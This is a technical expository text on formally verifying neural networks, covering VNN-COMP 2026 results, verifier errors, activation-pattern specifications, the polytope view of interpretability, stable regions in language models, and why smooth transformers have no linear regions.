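VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
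| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Lifetime prediction for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators with a second network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | Not listed | Every pixel | 38 of 60 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. The generators are much larger than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but only five numbers can vary, each within a small range. The size of the input set matters too. The safety certificates must hold over a control system's entire bounded state space, which is feasible with at most six inputs. For image classifiers, the set usually contains only slightly altered copies of one image.

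The last two rows make verifiers look weaker than they are on typical images, because the organisers of those tests chose hard problems. A broader test used the same six verifiable classifiers with 10,000 images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%), and on 14% of the problems for one of the networks.

Those classifiers also show how much accuracy can be lost in making such proofs possible. One network for the CIFAR-10 photographs labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier could also prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stays correct under changes of that size for 35.5%.

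### Mistakes by verifiers

Verifiers can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, a new program, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. PyRAT and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, mainly by having an AI model write the code.

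A program with a clean record may still have produced false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the correct answer and notice a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. Some of the test problems therefore have known answers. One group consists of networks built from 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution. Another group contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find.

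Rounding complicates even this check. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers now run every counterexample with the same software, fixed at specific versions. In the long term, they want verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check, much as the weights from a linear program let anyone confirm its minimum.

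### Describing a set by its neurons

Someone has to choose the set of inputs for a verifier, and boxes around known images rarely contain new ones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distance between MNIST images as the largest difference in any pixel. For every digit, even the two most similar images were much more than 0.05 apart, the largest change used in the 2021 competition. They conclude that proofs around all the training images would cover none of the test images. Larger boxes don't solve the problem, because they contain inputs that the network gets wrong. For example, changing the pixels of one training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 can make the network label it 8.

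Another way to describe a set is with a partial pattern, which fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free, so it can cover many activation regions. For example, in the six-neuron network from the first section, the partial pattern ???0?? requires only that neuron 4 is off, which is true in five of the seven activation regions.

Inputs that share a partial pattern have less in common than inputs in one activation region. The neurons that the pattern leaves free can differ between two such inputs, so the network may apply a different affine function to each. A tester's findings about one input's sensitivities, or about the effect of deleting a neuron, may not hold for the other.

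The set also doesn't have to be convex. Neuron 4 is off at (−3, −1) and (3, 2) but on at their midpoint, (0, 0.5). The convex-hull rule therefore doesn't always work for partial patterns. It still works if the pattern fixes every neuron in the layers before the last layer it constrains, because each condition is then linear in the input.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used partial patterns to write rules of the form "if these neurons have these states, the network gives this output", which a verifier can then prove. According to Geng and colleagues, Gopinath's team found candidate rules by recording the states of all the neurons in one layer for many inputs, then training a decision tree (a branching series of yes/no questions) to predict the output from those states. Each route through the tree is a partial pattern, so a single class can have several patterns. Prophecy, a tool described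 in 2025, extracts such rules automatically.

### Choosing a pattern from data

Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class, with neurons from all layers. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on all the training inputs of one class.
2. For each neuron, calculate the share of these inputs for which it is on.
3. Fix the neuron as on if this share is at least δ, and as off if it is at most 1 − δ.
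4. Leave all the other neurons free.

One example uses a network of six neurons and ten points from one class. Eight of the points have the pattern 100101 and two have 110101, so only neuron 2 differs. With δ = 1, the method leaves neuron 2 free, and all ten points follow the partial pattern 1?0101. With δ = 0.8, it fixes neuron 2 as off, and only eight points follow the resulting pattern, 100101.

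The value of δ applies to each neuron separately, not to the pattern as a whole. With δ = 0.99, each fixed neuron can exclude up to 1% of the training inputs. If 100 neurons each excluded a different 1%, no input would follow the whole pattern.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on MNIST networks with 1,024 and 1,536 neurons. The test set contains 1,135 images of the digit 1:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Share | Images of other digits that follow it |
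|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 99.0% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 84.5% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 40.2% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 11.1% | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, a verifier called Marabou proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every input that follows this pattern, however far the input is from a known image. The proof therefore applies to 959 test images that were not used to choose the pattern.

The paper's headline figure of 84% is for this digit alone, which has the highest coverage. For the other nine digits at δ = 0.99, coverage ranges from about 71% for 8 to 82% for 9, and the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for 1. If such proofs exist for all ten digits, they would cover 7,815 of the 10,000 test images. That would be a very large improvement on full activation patterns, since no two test images had the same full pattern in Lee and colleagues' network with ordinary training.

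Geng and colleagues also checked whether an input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. They could construct such an input for any pair of digits with δ = 1.00, but proved that none exists with δ = 0.99. For some pairs the proof needs no verifier, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off.

### Coverage against proof

Fixing more neurons makes a proof easier but lowers coverage. Each fixed neuron adds a condition, so fewer inputs follow the pattern and fewer potential counterexamples remain. The verifier also has one fewer neuron to split on. For example, if the pattern fixes a neuron as on, the verifier can replace max(0, z) with z and add the condition z ≥ 0. When the pattern fixes every neuron, one activation region is left, and one linear program is enough to check the property.

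The results for digit 1 show this trade-off. With δ = 1.00, the pattern covers 99% of the test images but is too loose to prove. Even when Geng and colleagues considered only inputs within 0.2 of one image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine other digits. With δ = 0.99, it ruled out all nine with no limit on distance, but coverage fell by almost 15 percentage points. Lowering δ further only reduces coverage, because 0.99 is already low enough for the proof.

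Restricting a box around an image to inputs that follow a pattern can also make it easier to verify. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST problems with known counterexamples from the 2021 competition. When they considered only inputs that also followed the digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the property for all seven with pixel changes of up to 0.05, and for six with changes of up to 0.3.

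Proving a property for inputs that follow a pattern doesn't make the network more robust, because the known counterexamples still exist outside the pattern. Anyone who relies on the proof has to check whether each new input follows the pattern and treat those that don't as unproven. An attacker can still fool the network with an input outside the pattern, but the check would flag it.

The evidence for photographs is weaker. Geng and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLUs and again took seven problems with known counterexamples. The method found no pattern at δ = 1.00. The table gives the number of problems Marabou could prove at lower values:

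| Largest change to any pixel | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.024 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.12 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Each of these proofs rules out only one of the nine wrong labels. Geng and colleagues also give no figures for how many new photographs follow the patterns. On MNIST, the patterns with δ = 0.90 covered only 3% to 14% of a digit's test images. If coverage is similar for photographs, the best results in the table apply to few of them.

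### Freeing neurons that the proof doesn't need

The method fixes a neuron whenever it behaves consistently for a class, even if it has little effect on the output. Fixing such a neuron excludes inputs without helping the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore look for minimal patterns, which fix only as many neurons as the proof needs.

The basic method starts with a pattern for which a verifier has proved the property. It frees one neuron and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, the method fixes it again. It then does the same for each remaining neuron. One pass is enough, because if the proof fails when a neuron is freed, it will also fail when that neuron and others are free. Trying the neurons in a different order might leave fewer of them fixed, though.

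This takes one run of the verifier per neuron. For 1,024 neurons at ten minutes per run, that would take about a week. A second method saves time by testing random groups of neurons. A third uses known counterexamples to estimate which neurons are essential, and runs the verifier only at the end. Counterexamples help because a valid pattern must exclude all of them, so each must differ from the pattern in at least one fixed neuron.

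An example from ACAS Xu shows how much coverage a tester can gain. It concerns the inputs for which a network advises a weak left turn in one type of head-on encounter:

| Set covered by the proof | Share of the weak-left inputs |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three known inputs | 4.2% |
| Pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.6% |
| Pattern learned from all weak-left inputs | 26.4% |
| The same pattern after freeing unnecessary neurons | 32.4% |

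The final pattern covers almost eight times as much as the boxes but still leaves out two thirds of the inputs. A single pattern may be too restrictive for a class with such an irregular shape. Several patterns per class, as in Gopinath and colleagues' decision trees, could cover more, but each would need its own proof.

### Rules checked only on samples

For large networks, even one proof may be impractical. The 2024 paper estimates the essential neurons of VGG-19, a large image classifier, but says that verifying the resulting patterns is impractical with current tools. It suggests using the patterns as empirical signs of a confident prediction.

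A tester can still estimate how reliable such a rule is. Suppose n new inputs follow the pattern and all get the expected output. If they are drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that the rule fails for less than about 3/n of future inputs that follow the pattern. For 959 inputs, this limit is about 0.3%. For 24 inputs, the number of images of a 5 that follow their pattern at δ = 0.90, it is about 12%. A narrower pattern may be more reliable, but fewer inputs follow it, so the tester has less evidence of this.

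Such a limit may be good enough for monitoring everyday use but, like the coverage estimates, it doesn't hold against an attacker.

The verification competition gives some idea of how sampling compares with proof. SobolBox, one of the entrants, tries inputs spread across the set and uses optimisation to push the outputs to their extremes. If it finds no violation, it may answer that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that this isn't a proof. In 2025, the organisers accepted 1,122 of these answers and recorded 55 incorrect results for the program. When they also allowed counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth, the number of incorrect results rose to 437. In many cases, then, the property held by no more than a millionth, if it held at all, and sampling had not detected this. In 2026, SobolBox had only two incorrect results, but it also gave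 far fewer answers.

### When a proved output is wrong

As with a single region, a proof about a pattern doesn't show that the network's prediction is right. With δ = 0.99, 7,815 MNIST test images followed the pattern of the digit on their label, and 24 followed the pattern of a different digit. A proof for all ten patterns would guarantee that the network's predictions for those 24 images differ from their labels.

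Some of the labels may be wrong. Geng and colleagues show examples of such images and argue that a person would often agree with the network. One is labelled 7 but follows the verified pattern for 1, although their table gives a count of zero for such images at δ = 0.99.

The proved pattern is better described as a sufficient condition for the network to answer "1" than as a machine-checkable definition of the digit, which Geng and colleagues suggest it could be. The pattern leaves out 176 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, and the proof does not rule out that an image resembling random noise could follow it. The evidence that images following the pattern are 1s comes from the labelled test set, where at most one of about 960 such images is not a 1. The error rate is therefore probably below 0.5% for similar images, but it is unknown for other kinds of image.

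## Treating neighbouring regions as nearly the same

A new input often lies outside every set that a tester has proved anything about, but it may be just across a boundary from a tested region. The two regions normally differ in the state of a single neuron out of perhaps a thousand. If we could safely assume that the network therefore does almost the same thing in both, a test result could be extended from one region to the next.

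### Groups of regions as units of explanation

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* makes the fullest case for this idea. Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture wanted to find the right units for explaining what a network has learned. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

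Many researchers instead use directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer. Ideally, each direction stands for one feature of the input. Black and colleagues object that a direction's meaning can depend on scale, because multiplying all the values in a hidden layer by the same factor can switch later neurons on or off. When they scaled up these values for an image of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah.

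Within one region, moving along a direction changes the output at a constant rate, because a single affine function applies. This also holds for hidden layers, if we treat a layer's values as the input to the rest of the network. But there are far too many regions to explain one by one, so Black and colleagues propose grouping them. They argue that neighbouring regions differ in one neuron, so unless some weights are unusually large, regions with similar patterns should apply similar functions on average. They measure similarity by the Hamming distance, the number of digits in which two patterns differ. A feature is then a group of nearby regions that apply similar functions.

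They also give a reason to expect boundaries to fall between different meanings. A network that represents more features than it has neurons must use each neuron for several features, so the features interfere with one another. A ReLU can remove interference that is too weak to turn the neuron on. Boundaries would then tend to lie where one feature replaces another.

### What changes when one neuron switches

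It is possible to calculate exactly how much two neighbouring regions differ. Suppose that one neuron switches at the boundary between them and all the others keep their states. Let z(x) be the sum that enters this neuron. It depends only on earlier layers, so the same affine formula gives it on both sides. The neuron outputs z(x) where it is on and zero where it is off. Let u be the rate at which the network's output changes with the neuron's output. This rate is also the same on both sides, because the later neurons don't switch. If f_on and f_off are the two regions' affine functions, then

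f_on(x) − f_off(x) = u · z(x).

On the boundary, z is zero and the two functions agree. The difference grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

In the two-neuron network from the earlier proofs, the margin in the region with pattern 11 is −x₁ − 3x₂ + 2.5. At (0.5, 0.6), the sum entering neuron 1 is −0.1, so this input lies across that neuron's boundary. The formula for pattern 11 gives a margin of 0.2 there, but the true margin is 0.3. Neuron 1 contributes to the margin at a rate of u = 1, so the formula's error is 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1.

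Unlike the output, the sensitivities in A (the Jacobian) change abruptly when the neuron switches. The change is a rank-one matrix in which every row is a multiple of g, the gradient of z. In the example, the gradient of the margin goes from (−1, −3) to (−2, −2), a change of (−1, 1), which is −1 times the gradient of x₁ − x₂. On one side of the boundary x₂ has three times the effect of x₁ on the margin, and on the other their effects are equal, however close together the two inputs are. An output may therefore carry over approximately to a neighbouring region when an explanation based on A doesn't.

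Neighbouring regions can also differ in more than one neuron. In the six-neuron network from the first section, the regions with patterns 010110 and 001001 meet along the left half of the horizontal axis but differ in five neurons. This requires special weights and biases, because several neurons have to switch at exactly the same place.

### Why the number of differing neurons is not enough

A straight line from a tested input x to a new input x′ may cross several boundaries. Each crossing adds one correction to the tested region's affine function, which we can call f_x:

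f(x′) = f_x(x′) + u₁|z₁(x′)| + u₂|z₂(x′)| + … + u_k|z_k(x′)|.

Here u_i and z_i are the rate and the formula for the sum that apply where the line crosses the boundary of neuron i. The absolute values are correct whether the neuron switches on or off. In the two-neuron network, the rates are 1 for neuron 1 and −2 for neuron 2. The table applies the formula for pattern 11 to four inputs in other regions:

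| New input | Pattern | Differing neurons | Margin from the old formula | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | 01 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| (0.05, 1) | 01 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 00 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (0.35, 0.55) | 00 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The largest error, 0.95, occurs at an input where only one neuron differs, and the old formula gives the wrong winner there. At (0.35, 0.55), two neurons differ but the old formula is exactly right because the corrections, 0.2 and −0.2, cancel.

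The Hamming distance can't bound the error because it contains no information about u or z. Multiplying the weight from neuron 1 to the output by 100 would make that neuron's corrections 100 times larger without changing any pattern. u can also be zero, which happens when the whole next layer is off, a case that *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) has to exclude by assumption.

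Black and colleagues claim only that similar patterns imply similar functions "in expectation". To measure the difference between two functions, they suggest subtracting one function's matrix from the other's and taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When one neuron switches, this equals the length of u times the length of g. For the margin in the two-neuron network, it is √2 for neuron 1 and 2√2 for neuron 2, so even in this small network, changing one digit of the pattern can change the function twice as much as changing another.

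### Tests on trained networks

Black and colleagues first checked whether inputs with similar patterns have similar meanings. They ran the language model GPT-2 small on a large collection of text, recorded which neurons received positive sums, and grouped words and word fragments by the Hamming distance between their patterns. Some groups had a clear theme. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials. GPT-2 has a smooth activation function, so these patterns don't define exact linear regions.

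The result is still interesting, because the patterns don't include how strongly each neuron responds. But it shows only that inputs with similar meanings tend to have similar patterns, not that the network applies similar functions to them. In the same model, Black and colleagues used a standard method to find 64 directions in one layer. These directions mostly seemed to have a single meaning too, even though they ran through many regions.

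In another experiment, Black and colleagues compared pairs of images in InceptionV1. For each pair, they divided the Hamming distance between the patterns by the distance between the images' hidden-layer values, which gives a rough density of boundaries between the two images. The density was higher for images from different classes than for images from the same class, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. An untrained network didn't show this difference. The difference is almost certainly real (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but it was small enough that two images with few boundaries between them could easily belong to different classes.

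The results were less favourable when they scaled the values in a hidden layer up and down. They had predicted that the network's label would tend to change where boundaries are dense. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original values and zero, even when they replaced the values with random noise. They crossed fewer boundaries as they scaled the values up, but the label still changed in many places. They concluded that dense boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

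The two-neuron network shows why a label can change without the input crossing a region boundary. Multiplying the input (1, 0.2) by 1.6 gives (1.6, 0.32). Both neurons stay on, but the margin falls from 0.9 to −0.06, so the label changes to the rival.

### Would directions explain as much?

Black and colleagues weren't sure that studying regions is worth the extra complexity. It adds little if networks mostly represent features as directions that have the same meaning in every region. Grouping regions also makes it hard to separate an input into features, because each input belongs to only one group.

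A reader raised this problem in the online discussion of the paper. With directions, one could add "sunny day" to a photo of a duck, but it isn't clear how to do this with regions. The reader suggested that sunny photos might share a partial pattern, meaning the same states for some subset of neurons. The authors thought something similar might work, but expected such patterns to interact in ways that would prevent simple addition.

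Another objection was that training a transformer should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Transformers rescale their internal values to a roughly standard size before each layer uses them, which keeps the direction but can move the values into another region. The authors found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both, since rescaling would never cross a boundary if all boundaries passed through the origin. They added that the nonlinear steps would still need an explanation. The critic answered that the directions view already allows for those steps, because they can turn meaningful directions in one layer into meaningful directions in the next.

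The objection is serious for anyone trying to explain a network, especially since the directions in GPT-2 small also had clear meanings. But it doesn't help a tester much, because a direction that has had the same effect on every tested input could still have a different effect on the next one.

### Many regions, similar functions

Large trained networks seem to have many regions with similar functions. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared the number of regions along a path with how far the network departs from a straight line, measured as the area between its output and the line joining its values at the two ends of each segment. For example, max(0, x) and 0.01 · max(0, x) both have two regions between −1 and 1, but the area is 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

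They tested two types of image classifier along paths through slightly shifted copies of training photographs. The number of regions correlated weakly with the area, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27. They then trained wider and wider versions of one classifier on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. The number of regions kept rising with width, but the area rose only until the network was just large enough to fit every label, then fell. The larger networks therefore had more boundaries, but the corrections at those boundaries were smaller or cancelled out more.

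Sattelberg and colleagues tested the similarity of functions more directly in 2020. In their MNIST networks, even the simple ones, fewer than 1% of images shared a region with another image. For each of the ten outputs, they sorted the affine functions into clusters and replaced each image's own function with the average of the nearest cluster. The table shows the resulting test accuracy:

| Network | Original | 1 cluster per output | 10 clusters | 10,000 clusters |
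|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 93.8% |

Ten functions per output reproduce most of what Inception-v3 does on these images, although errors rise from 92 to 340. ResNet-152 loses far more accuracy. The clusters can't replace the network, because finding the nearest one requires the image's original function. Sattelberg and colleagues warn that MNIST is nearly linear, so harder tasks may give worse results.

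The training method also affects how similar the functions on neighbouring regions are. According to Huchette and colleagues, Zhang and Wu found that batch normalisation makes gradients vary more between neighbouring regions. A tester who finds similar neighbouring functions in one network therefore can't assume that another network has them too.

### Stable regions in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for larger regions in language models, where the output barely changes even though many neurons switch. They studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to a list of values called the residual stream. The researchers recorded this list after the first layer for two prompts, then ran the rest of the model on 50 evenly spaced points along the line between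 the two lists.

When the prompts had different meanings, the output hardly changed near either end of the line but changed sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For some pairs with similar meanings, such as two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a steady rate, which they interpret as a sign that both prompts lie in one stable region. Untrained models had no such regions. The boundaries sharpened with training and were sharper in larger models.

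Stable regions appear to be much larger than linear regions. In one model, the line between two prompts usually seemed to cross only one stable boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. A gate changing sign is similar to a neuron switching on or off. The true number of sign changes is probably higher, because the count covers only one layer and compares only the two ends of the line. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about size indirect and mention that Google's Gemma models were an exception.

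A stable region also differs from a linear region in that the model may use different functions within it, though the output changes little. The output can change a lot within a linear region, even though the function stays the same.

More recent work shows that stability depends on the direction of the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the values in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. To find directions that might represent features, they compared pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Rotating towards one of these directions began to have a substantial effect at a smaller angle than rotating towards a mixture of two.

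They summarise the difference with an exponent p. A value of 2 means mixtures get no special treatment, and higher values mean the model is more sensitive to the pure directions. They found p ≈ 2.3 for the directions from sentence pairs and p ≈ 2 for random ones. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, a value of 2.3 means an even mixture of them can go only about 5% further, measured by the sine of the angle, before the output changes noticeably. This supports the view that models treat some directions as special, but the effect is small.

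The overall variation between directions matters more to a tester. On one measure, the most sensitive direction had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive, which makes stability along a few tested directions weak evidence about the rest. The reported results are also medians over 30 short texts, so individual inputs could be much less stable.

### From measured similarity to an error bound

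To extend a result across a boundary, the tester needs a limit on the corrections that holds for every input in the new set. Suppose the tester has studied the region with pattern 11 in the two-neuron network and wants to include nearby inputs for which neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off, x₂ is at most 0.4, and z₂, the sum entering neuron 2, is at least −0.2. For these inputs, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so the formula for pattern 11 gives a margin of at least −1 − 2 × 0.4 + 2.5 = 0.7. The correction is −2|z₂|, which is at least −0.4. The true margin is then at least 0.3, so the network gives the desired output for every input in the new set.

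In a large network, hundreds of neurons may switch, and the tester needs limits on u and z for all of them. If these limits cover only the size of each correction, the tester has to add up the sizes and can't count on corrections cancelling out. At (0.35, 0.55), this gives an error limit of 0.4, although the actual error is zero. Verifiers already calculate limits on z across a set and can use them to prove the property directly, without a tested region nearby. Starting from a neighbouring region may therefore save little work.

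Without such limits, the tester can still compare the old formula with the true output on a sample of new inputs. This estimates how often the error exceeds a chosen tolerance and can show where further tests would be most useful. It doesn't prove anything about an untested input, which would require an error bound smaller than the margin that the old formula gives.

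## Why a standard transformer has no linear regions

All the exact methods so far depend on the ReLU being a straight line on either side of zero. Most language models today are transformers, whose nonlinear parts are mostly smooth curves. A standard transformer has no linear regions, not even tiny ones, unless it computes the same affine function for every input.

### The parts of a transformer

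A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of d numbers. For a text of T tokens, the input to the rest of the model is a point in a space of d × T dimensions. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in two steps, attention and a feed-forward step.

In the attention step, the layer multiplies each position's numbers by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores one position for another by multiplying the matching entries of the query and the key and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_n into positive weights that add up to 1:

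weight of position j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n)).

The output is the average of the values with these weights.

The feed-forward step processes each position separately. It works like a small ReLU network, but usually has a smooth function in place of max(0, z). Two common choices are SiLU, which is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU, which is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A gated layer, such as SwiGLU, computes two affine functions of its input, applies SiLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

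Most models also rescale the numbers before each step. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides each number by √(m + ε), where m is the average of the squared numbers and ε is a small positive constant. It then multiplies each result by a fixed weight.

Reports on recent open-weight models confirm these choices. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses SwiGLU and RMSNorm, and also applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys inside attention. The models in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) use RMSNorm too. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and reports that SiLU is the only component all five share. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) lists the feed-forward functions of 18 well-known models, all of which use SiLU, GELU or a gated version of one of them.

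### Affine somewhere means affine everywhere

These parts are real-analytic, which means that near every input, each equals a power series, a sum of constants times powers of the difference from that input. For example, eᶻ equals 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 and so on. The ReLU is not real-analytic, because it equals 0 just below zero and z just above, and no single power series matches both.

Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic. So are quotients whose denominator is never zero. This covers every part of the transformer:

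- The denominator of softmax is a sum of positive numbers.
- The denominator of SiLU, 1 + e⁻ᶻ, is always greater than 1.
- GELU multiplies z by a function whose power series converges everywhere.
- RMSNorm takes the square root of m + ε, which is always positive because ε is.

Language models also exclude later positions from each average, but this rule doesn't depend on the embeddings, so it creates no pieces. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the whole model is real-analytic in its input embeddings. Their proof uses LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the mean, but the same argument works for RMSNorm. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also treats transformers with these parts as real-analytic.

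Suppose that one of the model's output scores, f(x), equals an affine function Ax + b on some small open set of inputs. The difference f(x) − Ax − b is real-analytic, and it is zero throughout the set. By a theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues take from Mityagin (2015), a real-analytic function on a connected open space is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The open set has volume, so the difference is zero everywhere, and the score is the same affine function for all inputs of that length.

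Transformers that normalize before each sublayer usually apply a final RMSNorm before computing the output scores. Each number an RMSNorm outputs is at most √d times its fixed weight in magnitude, so the scores are bounded. An affine function that is bounded over the whole space must be constant. If a score differs between any two inputs of the same length, it is therefore not affine over the whole space, and so it has no linear region. The same holds for an output margin.

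Some papers nevertheless count the linear regions of transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) states that their number can grow exponentially with depth. The paper constructs transformers that approximate piecewise linear functions, so its count is best read as a count for the functions being approximated. A smooth function can come very close to a piecewise linear one without having any linear region. For example, SiLU(100z)/100 stays within 0.003 of max(0, z) but is curved everywhere. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) note that softmax is smooth, so the standard methods for counting regions don't apply to it directly. They count regions in a limiting case where a hard maximum replaces softmax.

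### How each part bends the function

The general argument shows that a transformer has no linear regions, but it doesn't show which parts are responsible. If only one part caused the problem, an engineer could replace it. In fact, none of the four parts in this table has a linear region of its own:

| Part | What varies | Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention with keys 0 and 1 and values 0 and 1 | The query | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 |
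| RMSNorm applied to the pair (x, 1), first output | x | 0, 1, 1.26 |
| SiLU | Its input | 0, 0.73, 1.76 |
| Gated unit x · SiLU(x) | x | 0, 0.73, 3.52 |

In the attention example, the scores for a query q are 0 and q, so the output is e^q/(1 + e^q). Raising q from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.23, from 0.50 to 0.73. If the function were affine, raising q from 1 to 2 would add another 0.23 and give 0.96, but the output is 0.88.

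Attention would not be affine even without softmax. Each value would be multiplied by its score, the product of a query and a key, and all three depend on the input. If tokens are single numbers that serve as their own queries, keys and values, doubling every token makes the output eight times as large.

For inputs of two or more numbers, RMSNorm without its constant ε is not affine on any open set. Multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change the output, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both give about (0.85, 1.13). Suppose that RMSNorm equals Ax + b on some open set. For any x in the set, the set also contains tx for every t close enough to 1. Both inputs have the same output, so tAx + b = Ax + b, and choosing t ≠ 1 gives Ax = 0. This holds for every x in the set, so A is zero and the output is constant there. But the output changes with the direction of the input, which varies within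 any open set. For example, (4, 3) gives about (1.13, 0.85).

In practice, the constant is so small that it barely changes this. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) lists a value of 10⁻⁵ for two small language models with SwiGLU layers. For numbers with an average square of 1, this value changes the output by about 0.0005%.

SiLU comes closest to preserving linear regions. It never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.28, and the difference is below 0.001 once the neuron's input is more than about 9 away from zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, SiLU(20) even rounds to exactly 20. Black, Sharkey and colleagues therefore suggest in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that their approach could extend to such functions through "soft" polytopes, although they set out the exact theory only for networks without attention. But two inputs in the same soft polytope are not guaranteed to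 share an affine function. A tester who treated SiLU as ReLU would need to bound the error from every neuron. This error is largest when the neuron's input is about 1.3 above or below zero, and it can add up over many neurons and layers.

Using a ReLU as the gate doesn't make a gated unit piecewise linear. If the gate is max(0, x₁) and the other factor is x₂, the unit outputs x₁x₂ whenever the gate is on. The inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give 3, but their midpoint, (2, 2), gives 4. If the tester checks that the output stays below 3.5, both inputs pass and the midpoint fails. The convex-hull rule, which let a tester extend a result from several inputs to all their mixtures, therefore fails even though the gate is on for all three inputs.

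DeepSeek's engineers recommend replacing SwiGLU with a simpler function that needs no exponentials or divisions, to speed up the calculation. If developers chose the ReLU, the feed-forward step would be piecewise linear again, but attention and RMSNorm would still not be.

### Models with some sharp boundaries

Some transformers are not real-analytic because they have ReLU feed-forward layers, and many current models contain other sharp switches. These switches divide the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the state of every switch is fixed and the rest of the model is real-analytic, so the earlier argument applies to each connected piece separately. A score is therefore either affine on the whole piece or not affine on any open set inside it. The score could be affine on a piece in special cases, such as when it is constant there, but in a model with softmax and RMSNorm in every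 layer it will normally be curved on every piece.

Expert routing is the most common switch. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a version with 384 experts per layer, from which the router picks six, giving about 4 trillion possible combinations for one token in one layer. The choice is fixed for a given text in the first three layers, where it depends only on which token it is, but in the other 58 it depends on the activations at that position.

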